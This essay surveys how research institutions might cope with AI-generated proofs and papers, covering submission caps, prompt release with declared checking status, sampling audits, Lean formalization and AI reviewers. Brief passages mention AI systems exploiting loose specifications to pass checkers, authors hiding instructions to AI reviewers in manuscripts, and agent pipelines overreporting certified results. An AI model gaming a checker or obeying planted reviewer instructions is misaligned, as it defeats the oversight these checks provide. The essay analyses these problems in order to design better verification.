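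Naito's cap limits what enters review, but not what is released. That is enough at a patent office, because an application has no force until an examiner grants it. But an author whom a journal turns away can post the paper online the same day, and anyone can act on it. To justify limits on release, supporters must also show that releasing unchecked findings does enough harm to outweigh the value of having them early.

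Achim's model gives even less support to limits than it first appears to. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. The loss occurs because the editor can't observe quality, and a quota would not fix this, since each researcher in the model already submits only one project. Achim proposes better preliminary screening, faster ways to verify, fees that rise with a paper's scope, and payment for reviewers' time. A quota might still help in practice if it made authors choose their best work, but the model does not include that effect.

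A limit also becomes harsher the longer growth continues. In the earlier example, with fixed capacity and 30 per cent growth, reviewers could handle only about 9 per cent of submissions after ten years. The rest would wait for a proper review or never get one. The institution would then be running something close to a lottery, and people would have good reason to look for another way to get their work checked.

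Naito presents the remedy as a way to gain time. In simulations with assumed growth rates, a limit on submissions, combined with a scheme that scores them by size and makes the largest wait, delays overload from year 5 to year 8 in the median case. If authors learn to get around the scoring within about six years, the advantage disappears in most runs. If the number of submissions grows but the work per submission does not, the limit alone prevents overload for all 30 years simulated. Naito hopes institutions would use the extra time to develop mechanical checks where they can and to change the rules and processes that create so much reviewing work.

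## The case for prompt release with the state of checking declared

Naito's cap would let authors post online whatever it kept out of review, and supporters of prompt release see nothing wrong with that. They think an unchecked finding does little harm as long as readers know it is unchecked, so whoever has one should publish it early and say accurately how far it has been checked.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* is the fullest statement of this position. AGMAI published it on 29 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced, without details, that its model had solved more than 100 open problems. AGMAI had asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like in that situation, and it reports that a "clear plurality" of the more than 600 replies supported its recommendations. A plurality can be well under half, and people who answer an open call are not a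 representative sample, so the replies are evidence that many mathematicians hold this view, but not that most do. AGMAI also asked about results that already existed, and someone who wished that OpenAI had never produced them, as AGMAI did, could still want to see them quickly.

### What AGMAI asks of AI companies

AGMAI starts from a long-standing norm that mathematicians understand the argument of any paper they write, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. If a mathematician can say this of a paper produced with AI, AGMAI recommends the usual steps of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks where colleagues can ask questions. The longer list of recommendations is for papers that nobody yet understands, not even the people who prompted the model.

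For those papers, the company should first do the work that its own models can do with little computing time. It should search the literature and cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even where the model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), a member of the group, complains that recent high-profile releases combined "abject levels of scholarship" with very little effort at presentation. If 50 people each lose a day to a badly written proof, the company has saved a few hours of computing by using up 50 days of other people's time. AGMAI accepts that models may fall short of a good human author, but expects companies to do the best they can.

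The papers should then go to a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every later change, because a company that hosts its own papers could quietly replace a flawed proof. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment on the papers there. Community repositories have support outside AGMAI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated ones.

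With each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. If it releases many results at once, it should also say how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve, because readers need to know about the failures to judge what the successes mean. OpenAI met part of this condition in October by reporting how many problems it had tried, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) noted.

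Of AGMAI's recommendations, its exception to formalization bears most directly on pace. If formalizing a proof would delay release unacceptably, the company should publish anyway and state how much of the formalization is done. For example, it might say that its Lean proof is complete except for some standard results that the field already accepts. AGMAI does not define an unacceptable delay. It objected to the Yang–Mills hold once the Lean proof was finished, which suggests that it would accept some delay for a machine check and very little after that.

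If a company publishes results that nobody understands, AGMAI holds it responsible for making sure that people come to understand them, which includes paying for that work. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, gives grants and conferences as examples. Nonprofit institutions that already distribute research money would choose what to support, rather than the company or AGMAI, and the amount would depend on how important and complex the results were.

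### Giving each claim its own status

AGMAI wrote for a few companies and one subject. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, extend the idea to research in general, after their own AI agents produced more in a few weeks than they could review in months. They point out that publishing relies on authors having checked their work before a referee does. Authors who have not done so, as in their case, have two bad options: they can publish as though they had checked everything, which would be false, or hold the work back until they have, in which case it may never appear.

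Supporters of prompt release propose labelling each claim as machine-checked, reviewed by AI agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person. A short record would also give the claim's assumptions, a link to the proof or to code that anyone can run, the results of a search for earlier work, and the claim's uses. This is more informative than one label for a whole paper. Suppose a paper contains a theorem proved in Lean, a numerical estimate that a second agent has recalculated, and a guess about an industrial use. Separate labels let a reader rely on the theorem, treat the estimate with some care and ignore the guess. Marking the whole paper "not peer reviewed" would hide these differences.

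The declared state of checking can itself be wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents at first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems in optimization. A later audit by other agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the bounds passed when the agents rechecked them. The other 81 had been wrongly reported as certified, though nobody showed that any of them was false.

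### Checking a sample

Someone still has to find out how far readers can trust a label such as "reviewed by AI agents". Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. Factories inspect goods this way when they make too many to examine individually.

Random sampling answers Naito's arithmetic, because the sample size depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the number of papers. If experts check n randomly chosen papers and find no serious errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For a limit of 1 per cent, they need to check about 300 papers. At six hours each, that takes 1,800 hours, whether the collection has 10,000 papers or 100,000. Checking all 100,000 would take 600,000 hours.

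The estimate is much rougher when the sample is small. If experts check 60 papers and find three with serious errors, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. The estimate also applies only to the kind of work they sampled, so readers cannot use the error rate for one company's proofs to judge another's. Someone who posts five papers a year does not produce enough for a useful sample.

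A published error rate also does not identify which papers are wrong. If 5 per cent of OpenAI's 722 October papers had serious errors, about 36 would be wrong. The risk grows when papers depend on each other. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two others from the same release, and if each of the three had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious error, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one was flawed. People can use sampling to judge how much to trust a paper they have not read, but anyone about to spend a year building on a theorem should still have it checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow for this, since they want fields to demand more evidence where a failure would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse.

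### Reasons not to wait

The best-known argument for early release is that many readers will find errors that a few reviewers miss. This is true only when a paper has many readers. If a referee has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a particular error in a proof, two referees working independently will catch it 75 per cent of the time. If each casual reader has a 5 per cent chance, 50 of them will catch it 92 per cent of the time, but three will catch it only 14 per cent of the time. Open scrutiny should therefore work much better for a famous theorem than for a paper released with several hundred others.

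Events in 2026 loosely fit this pattern. In August, Anthropic reported a proof that more than 66 per cent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the centre line, up from the previous record of about 42 per cent. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that by September a mathematician had proved the same bound by a different method. This is better confirmation than most referees could give. But they also describe the first two papers by other researchers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction. Both studied what the construction depends on without checking the proof, so people who use a result do not necessarily test it.

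Errors in the October release came to light quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI may have found the mistake itself, which weakens this example as evidence for open scrutiny.

The case against secrecy is stronger. OpenAI's September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, said that the solved problems came from most areas of mathematics, so until the papers came out, mathematicians in almost any area could wonder whether their work was already redundant. A list of the solved problems, even without the proofs, would have reassured most of them.

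Whoever holds an unpublished finding can also build on it while nobody else can, and outsiders cannot tell whether the advantage was fair. The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how hard this is to settle afterwards. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems with the help of AI, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI announced its own. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's run began after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, its coding agent. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) includes the principle that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research. This rule is sound but difficult to enforce when the evidence is private. If either side had published earlier, there would at least be a public record of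 who had found what, and when.

Prompt release has a drawback for the researcher, though. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back one further result because they had not finished verifying it. They could have posted it as unverified to put the date of their claim on record, but a rival with ten thousand agents might then have finished it first. Prompt release suits people with complete results better than people with nearly complete ones, unless the field starts giving proper credit for partial work.

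Avasthi objects to arXiv's cap because it ties the scientific record to the hours that volunteers can spare, and adds that a cap is hardest on small and unfinished findings. A single figure with its data, or an analysis that led nowhere, can help another laboratory months or years before a polished paper would appear. An author limited to two submissions a month is unlikely to use one on a failed analysis. Under Avasthi's proposal, papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories would go through quickly, while papers that provide no such evidence would wait for a closer look. This would still delay some papers, but authors could avoid the delay by sharing more of the underlying work.

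### Whether readers heed the labels

The case for prompt release depends on readers noticing the label and acting on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, news outlets sometimes reported preprints as settled, although the servers marked them as not yet peer reviewed. A paper's warning can be lost in the press release, the news story or the headline, because everyone who passes it on has some reason to leave it out. This poses little risk to mathematicians, but a doctor or a patient might well act on an unchecked paper about a drug.

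But peer review is also a label, and Brodeur's teams found it unreliable when they tried to reproduce published psychology articles. Holding findings back until a journal approves them would therefore replace a warning that readers may ignore with an assurance that is often undeserved. Stating how far each claim has been checked should work better than either, at least among specialists, though it is less clear that a newspaper would print that information.

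Readers can also take a label too seriously. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet about it. In another experiment, only about a fifth of the participants who wrote with a language model mentioned it. If disclosure reduces trust, many authors will keep quiet, and the labels will be least accurate where readers most need them. Gusev and Bernal Neira want the record to describe what people or machines checked and what they found, because a bare statement that "AI was used" helps nobody.

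Knowing where a proof came from does help, however. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on the use of AI, warns that AI-written proofs tend to contain subtle errors, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* explains that policies of extra scrutiny could help catch them. Reviewers can apply extra scrutiny only if authors disclose that they used AI, so journals and employers would have to stop holding the disclosure against them.

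Some labels are also much easier to fake than others. Anyone can rerun a Lean file, so a false claim that a proof is machine-checked will soon be exposed if anyone cares about the theorem. A false claim that a person reviewed the work is harder to detect. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a signature looks the same from outside whether or not the signatory read the work, and someone whose agents write the papers can sign far more than they read. To make the label "reviewed by a person" informative, a repository would have to ask reviewers for a report.

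### Who pays for the checking

Early release leaves much of the checking to people who never asked for the work. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The burden is considerable even when mathematicians volunteer for it. In June, 30 of them spent two days refereeing answers from several AI systems to ten research questions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. That is 60 days of expert work, or six days per question across all the systems.

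Mathematicians would find it hard to ignore the papers. Someone who has worked on a problem for ten years can't ignore a 60-page document that claims to solve it. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly argue that people could ignore noise, but that their own results deserve review, even though some may turn out to be wrong.

AGMAI's main reply is that the companies should pay. It says they impose "substantial negative externalities", meaning harm to others, when they use mathematical results as marketing. Capucci (2026) welcomed this, along with AGMAI's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. Money would fund time for checking, but it can't quickly produce more people able to do it. The companies also may not pay. Hairer concedes that they can ignore all of the group's advice, and Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician who commented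 on Hairer's article, doubted that they lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards. Hairer answers that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better are in a poor position to complain. OpenAI did follow some of the advice in October, though it published on a site of its own choosing and kept testing its internal models.

Slower release would not by itself reduce the hours of checking needed, because the same papers would still have to be checked later. A rule that the producer must have a finding checked before publishing it would shift the cost to the producer, who would have to find and pay the reviewers. Prompt release gives up that leverage, because a company has less reason to pay for 50 days of expert time if it can publish on the first day with a note that nobody has checked the proof.

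Reputation replaces some of the lost incentive. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect readers to find errors in what they have released and to associate those errors with their names, and they accept this as a consequence of publishing early. This matters a great deal to two academics with careers to protect, but much less to someone who posts hundreds of papers under an unknown name.

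## The case for expanding checking instead of slowing output

Supporters of a third position want to expand checking until no limit on output is needed, and they expect AI to do most of the extra work. Naito assumes that people do the checking. Where machines can do it, capacity might grow as fast as output, since both would depend on the same models and computers. This is already nearly true for proofs and some software, but much less true for papers that argue in prose and hardly true at all for experiments.

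### How a proof assistant checks a proof

To formalize a proof, someone first states the theorem in Lean, with a precise definition of every term. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, usually with help from programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the result into a fully explicit derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

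A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. Given a = r + r and b = s + s, the proof must provide a number that gives a + b when added to itself. That number is r + s, and Lean's kernel checks that the equation a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) follows from the definition of addition. If the proof had used r + s + 1, the kernel would have rejected it, however persuasive the accompanying explanation.

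When software checks a proof, nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents and the model can try again. People do have to trust the checker's kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine closely.

A Lean file can still mislead. A proof may establish less than it seems to if it relies on a placeholder for an unfinished step or an assumption added as a new axiom. Both are easy to catch, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. It is harder to notice that a formal statement doesn't match the paper's claim. Suppose a definition accidentally requires a network to have two properties that no network can have together. Every statement about such networks is then true, because there are none, and Lean's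 kernel will accept a proof of any of them. AI systems rewarded for passing a checker have learned to exploit loose specifications in much the same way.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a machine check can reduce the reading a reviewer has to do. Fermat claimed around 1637 that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 13 million lines, and the only Lean people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic then used a separate program to confirm that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, so a reader who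 trusts Lean's kernel has only that line to check. In Naito's terms, the reviewer time for a formalized proof depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

Some statements are much longer than Fermat's. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalize arguments from a paper, and warns in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a reader may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol. The company still found this significantly easier than checking every argument by hand, particularly once Claude had put the Lean statements beside the English ones. The Yang–Mills committee needed about two weeks to decide whether a formal theory was the one physicists mean.

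### Old proofs and new ones

The classification of finite simple groups was a much larger test. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, covering the equivalent of 625 published pages a day. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 韩 (2026) recounts that an earlier project without such agents took 15 people six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification.

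The work also exposed errors that human readers had missed or passed over. Most were minor, such as misprints and dropped conditions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report the problem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and avoided it by taking another route. The classification survived, but mathematicians had relied on it for decades with these errors in print. Machine checking can therefore be both faster and stricter than the human review it replaces.

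Both projects started from proofs that people had already written, refereed and explained. A new AI proof may be harder to formalize because nobody has looked for its gaps. It may also be easier, since the same model can write the informal and formal proofs together, and Anthropic reports that Claude did this for many of its recent results. OpenAI had complete Lean proofs for only 42 per cent of its October results when it released them, so formalization had not caught up with production even at a company with enormous computing power. But if formalizing a major theorem takes days or weeks, a company that waited for the machine check would delay its results far less than one that waited for referees. Whether mathematicians should be satisfied with a checked proof that nobody understands is a separate dispute.

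### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't show that no bugs remain. At a million inputs a second, trying every possible eight-byte input would take more than 500,000 years. A proof can cover every input, but until recently such proofs took experts years, so few projects had them.

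Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to write proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a defence against AI systems that can now easily find and exploit bugs. The team converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude had to prove that the program would finish normally on every permitted input. If a real bug made the proof fail, someone had to fix the code before the proof could be completed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

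*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. They concern the compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so a mistake in the compiler could not invalidate them. Their coverage is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of processor running Linux. A library can also satisfy such a proof and still give wrong answers, because the specification requires only that the program not crash.

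People summarizing a proof can easily overlook limits like these. The Ethereum Foundation examined an announcement that a system for proving computations had been formally verified for "correctness". It found that the proofs covered only certain instructions and established only soundness, which means roughly that the system will not accept a false result. The proofs also assumed that the part of the design connecting the system's components worked properly. They were still useful, but a reader who knew only the headline would have trusted the system too much.

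### How well AI checks papers

Most papers have no formal statement for a kernel to check. The best controlled evidence on how well AI checks these papers comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

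| Type of team | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Human only | 94 per cent |
| AI-assisted | 91 per cent |
| AI-led | 37 per cent |

The AI-led teams also took longer. The AI-assisted teams reproduced about as many results as the human-only teams but found significantly fewer major coding errors, which is more worrying for this position. Perhaps people look less carefully when a machine is helping them, though the experiment does not establish this.

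These figures describe old models. The same group had already reported the experiment in a January 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, so it used a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier. Newer systems do much better. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (February 2026) compares an AI system with a human team that spent about 45 hours reproducing a 1996 sociology paper. The system was slightly less accurate on some demographic variables but better at recovering the paper's central finding.

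Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 published studies and had it write and run its own analysis five times for each. Claude produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of them, but closely matched the original effect size in only 24 per cent. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 closely matched the effect size more often, in 34 and 31 per cent, and agreed with the original conclusions about as often as Claude did.

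For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues also compared Claude with people who had reanalysed the same data. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95 per cent of cases and the people in 83 per cent. This doesn't show that Claude was the better checker, because the people were free to choose any defensible analysis, while Claude was told to test the paper's claim using the paper itself. Claude's estimates were moderately correlated with the original ones but almost unrelated to those of the human analysts. A checker that follows a paper's reasoning too closely will confirm some unsound papers along with many sound ones.

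Even a reliable reanalysis would replace only part of a review. In the earlier example, 200 papers a month needed six hours of review each, or 1,200 hours, and reviewers had 500. Suppose reproducing the analysis takes two of the six hours, and AI does it well enough that people need to repeat it for only one paper in five. Reviewing all the papers would still take 880 hours, and reviewers could cover 57 per cent of them, up from 42 per cent. To close the gap, AI would also have to take over some of the judgement.

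The evidence on judgement is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so even the best model may have had little skill.

AI can be a very good critic of a technical argument, though. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough and had got past its first human readers. The researchers told a Gemini model to review the paper, criticize its own review for invented problems, and then revise it. The model found a fatal flaw. The paper's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only statistically. Ordinary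 prompts often gave superficial reviews, so the procedure seems to have mattered, but one success is little evidence of how often the method works or how many false alarms it raises.

False alarms can make a reviewer almost useless, even one that catches most flawed papers. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, cite a journal run by AI agents, whose referees read only the text of each paper. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Suppose a journal with referees this accurate receives 100 papers, ten of them flawed. The referees would flag about 63 papers, of which about seven would be flawed. A flagged paper would have an 11 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 10 per cent for a paper chosen at random. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

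### Why experiments are slow to repeat

A reanalysis can't show that a result would hold in new data. If a drug seemed to work only because of which patients happened to be in the trial, a computer that reanalyses the same data will also find that it works. Someone has to repeat the experiment, and much of the time this takes isn't spent thinking or writing.

The cancer replications by Errington and colleagues took 197 weeks on average, 90 of them in the laboratory. If AI did everything outside the laboratory instantly, each replication would still take 90 weeks, a speedup of only about 2.2 times. Robots could shorten the laboratory work by running day and night, but they can't make cells and tumours grow faster. If half of the 90 weeks is spent waiting for that growth and robots do the rest three times as fast, a replication would take 60 weeks. That would be a great improvement, but it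 would still be far longer than the afternoon AI needs to draft a new paper.

Trials with patients are harder still to speed up. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. It therefore needs about 64 per group to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. If the participating hospitals can enrol 100 eligible patients a year, the larger trial will take eight years to recruit its 800 patients. Replications of other treatments for the same disease would compete for the same patients. Once a treatment looks effective, doctors may also have good ethical reasons not to withhold it from half the patients just to check.

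Incomplete descriptions of methods held up the cancer project, and automated laboratories would help most with this problem. A robot's instructions for an experiment exist as a file, which another laboratory with compatible equipment can run. The second laboratory should use its own materials, because reusing a contaminated chemical would give the same false result twice. Someone would also have to reserve machines for replication, because researchers can use the same robots to produce new findings, which usually bring more credit. Otherwise, automation could easily increase the backlog.

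### When faster screening makes the queue longer

Bichler and Gopal raise a similar objection to AI screening at journals. In their model, AI does technical checks instantly and people judge whether a paper matters. If reviewers can handle μ papers a month and M papers a month reach them, the average time in review is

T = 1/(μ − M).

AI can shorten the wait by saving reviewers time on each paper, which raises μ, or by rejecting bad papers before reviewers see them, which lowers M. But the technology that speeds up checking also makes papers cheaper to produce, so more arrive. Let G be the number of extra papers a month that reviewers can handle with AI's help, S the number that AI screens out, and E the number of additional papers that still reach reviewers. The wait becomes shorter only if

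G + S > E.

Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle ten papers a month and receive nine, so the average wait is one month. The journal then introduces an AI system that cuts the time reviewers spend on each paper by a fifth and rejects one flawed paper a month before it reaches them. Reviewers can now handle 12.5 papers a month and receive eight. The gain, G + S, is 3.5 papers a month. The table shows what happens if submissions rise in response.

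| Additional papers reaching reviewers each month | Average time in review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days |
| 2 | 12 days |
| 3.5 | 1 month, as before |
| 4 | 2 months |
| 4.5 or more | grows without limit |

The journal loses its whole gain if submissions rise by about 39 per cent and the screen catches none of the new papers. Such a rise is plausible, since Bichler and Gopal cite one of about 42 per cent at the journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT.

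A technical screen might well catch very few papers. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from marginal ones, which are correct but add almost nothing. A technical check cannot remove marginal papers because it finds no errors in them. Bichler and Gopal also describe an experiment in which AI agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. If AI makes papers technically cleaner and more numerous, better error detection will save reviewers less and less time.

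A journal in this position would gain more from AI that could recognize marginal papers. Bichler and Gopal show that, for the same improvement in detection, its effect on delay relative to better error detection is

(marginal papers / flawed papers) × (1 + e_m)/(1 + e_f),

where e_m and e_f measure how strongly each kind of author is deterred by a lower chance of getting past the screen. If marginal papers outnumber flawed ones three to one, and e_m is 1 while e_f is 0.5, recognizing marginal papers is worth four times as much. Unfortunately, this is the kind of judgement on which models did so badly in *TASTE*. A poor system would also reject good papers. The queue would still get shorter, but the journal's approval would become more trustworthy only if the system removed a larger share of the bad papers that reviewers would have accepted than of the good ones.

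A long queue can also drive away good authors. In the model, their papers make the journal's approval worth having, so as they leave, the journal becomes less attractive to those who remain. In one numerical example, good submissions fall gradually from 0.97 to 0.73 on the model's scale as bad ones rise from 0.1 to 0.4. When bad submissions reach about 0.68, good ones are still at 0.29, but a slight further increase sends them to zero. Better screening lets a journal withstand more bad papers, but it can't by itself bring back the good authors. This gives a journal near its limit some reason to cap submissions while it improves its screening.

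The objection is much weaker where a machine can do the whole check. Bichler and Gopal assume that every paper that passes the screen needs a person's time, and that the supply of that time is fixed in the short run. A repository that only wanted to know whether theorems were true could require a Lean proof with each submission, so authors would do most of the checking. People would still have to read the formal statements, so submissions could eventually overwhelm the repository, but only at a far higher volume than would overwhelm a journal.

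### Who checks the checker

If people can't read everything AI produces, they can't read everything an AI checker approves either. Formal proofs have a good solution to this problem, because ordinary programs can check them by following fixed rules. People can inspect such a program once and then use it on any number of proofs. Anthropic ran its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through two independent external checkers, so an error in one would probably not have let a false proof through.

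AI reviewers give no such guarantee, but a journal can measure how often they are wrong. It can plant errors in some papers, mix those papers with sound ones, and count the errors the reviewer misses and the false alarms it raises. A second AI reviewer helps if it makes different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of errors independently, only 4 per cent get past both. If they learned from similar data and the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 12 per cent get past both. Journals would have to measure this overlap, because even reviewers from different companies may miss the same errors.

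An AI reviewer's measured error rate can also become outdated as soon as authors adapt. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that fixed tests can make AI reviewers look more reliable than they are in use. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Others could ask a similar model for feedback and revise until the model approves, without improving the evidence.

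A proof checker will reject a false theorem every time unless the checker has a bug, but a reviewer that makes random mistakes may accept a bad paper if the author keeps resubmitting it. If a bad paper has a 5 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt, an author who submits 20 reworded versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A journal that relied on AI reviewers would therefore need to limit how often authors could resubmit, even if it had enough computing power to review every submission.

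## The case for slowing production until people understand the results

Many mathematicians would want AI companies to slow down even if machines could check every new proof perfectly. They think there will soon be plenty of correct proofs but too few people who understand them. Holding back finished proofs would not create more such people, so they want to limit production itself.

### What mathematicians asked for

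The best-known statement of this view is the declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas that others could study. An AI system can now produce a solution without any person gaining the ideas, and the medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

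Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by 22 September, according to Hairer, an original signatory. In it, the medallists call on companies, mathematicians and society to address the problem urgently, but they don't ask anyone to stop or slow down, and they accept that AI could deepen mathematical study.

AGMAI makes a more concrete request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on models closed to outside researchers. A company could comply by releasing the model to everyone, which would probably increase the number of proofs produced. The request is therefore at least as much about unequal access as about pace.

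The Association for Human Mathematics takes a harder line. It grew out of an essay by Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, which called for total opposition to AI in the subject and drew about 150 emails from mathematicians. The association had about 700 members by late September. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's large release, the association rejected the company's claim to have advanced mathematics and accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position. The accusation overstates what AGMAI wanted, since the group also asked for prompt release of any significant results that already existed.

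### What understanding adds to a correct proof

A small example shows the difference. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof checks the first case and then uses the identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which means that adding the next odd number always gives the next square. The proof establishes the result, but a picture explains it better. An n-by-n square of dots grows into the next square when an L-shaped border is added along two sides, and that border has 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The picture also suggests what to try next. Enlarging a cube in the same way adds 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes, so the numbers 1, 7, 19 and so on must add up to cubes.

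Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance this kind of understanding, and that the number of theorems they prove is a poor measure of it. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, and a controversy followed. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, and that people were unhappy because they could not learn from the calculation why it was true.

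De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked by a mechanical procedure, and an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. Complicated logical proofs used to come with intelligible ones, because nobody could write them without first having some of the ideas. OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes was a logical proof, but when De Toffoli and Duede wrote, four days after the announcement, it was unclear whether the accompanying manuscript gave an intelligible one.

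Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, breaks the process into more stages. After someone generates a proof, verification establishes that it is correct and exposition makes it readable. The result is accepted once other mathematicians have digested it and use it in their own work. Finally, the field works the result into its textbooks, usually with a better proof. AI has greatly sped up generation and verification, so Tao expects proofs to pile up before the later stages. In August, a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for a substantial number of them no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof.

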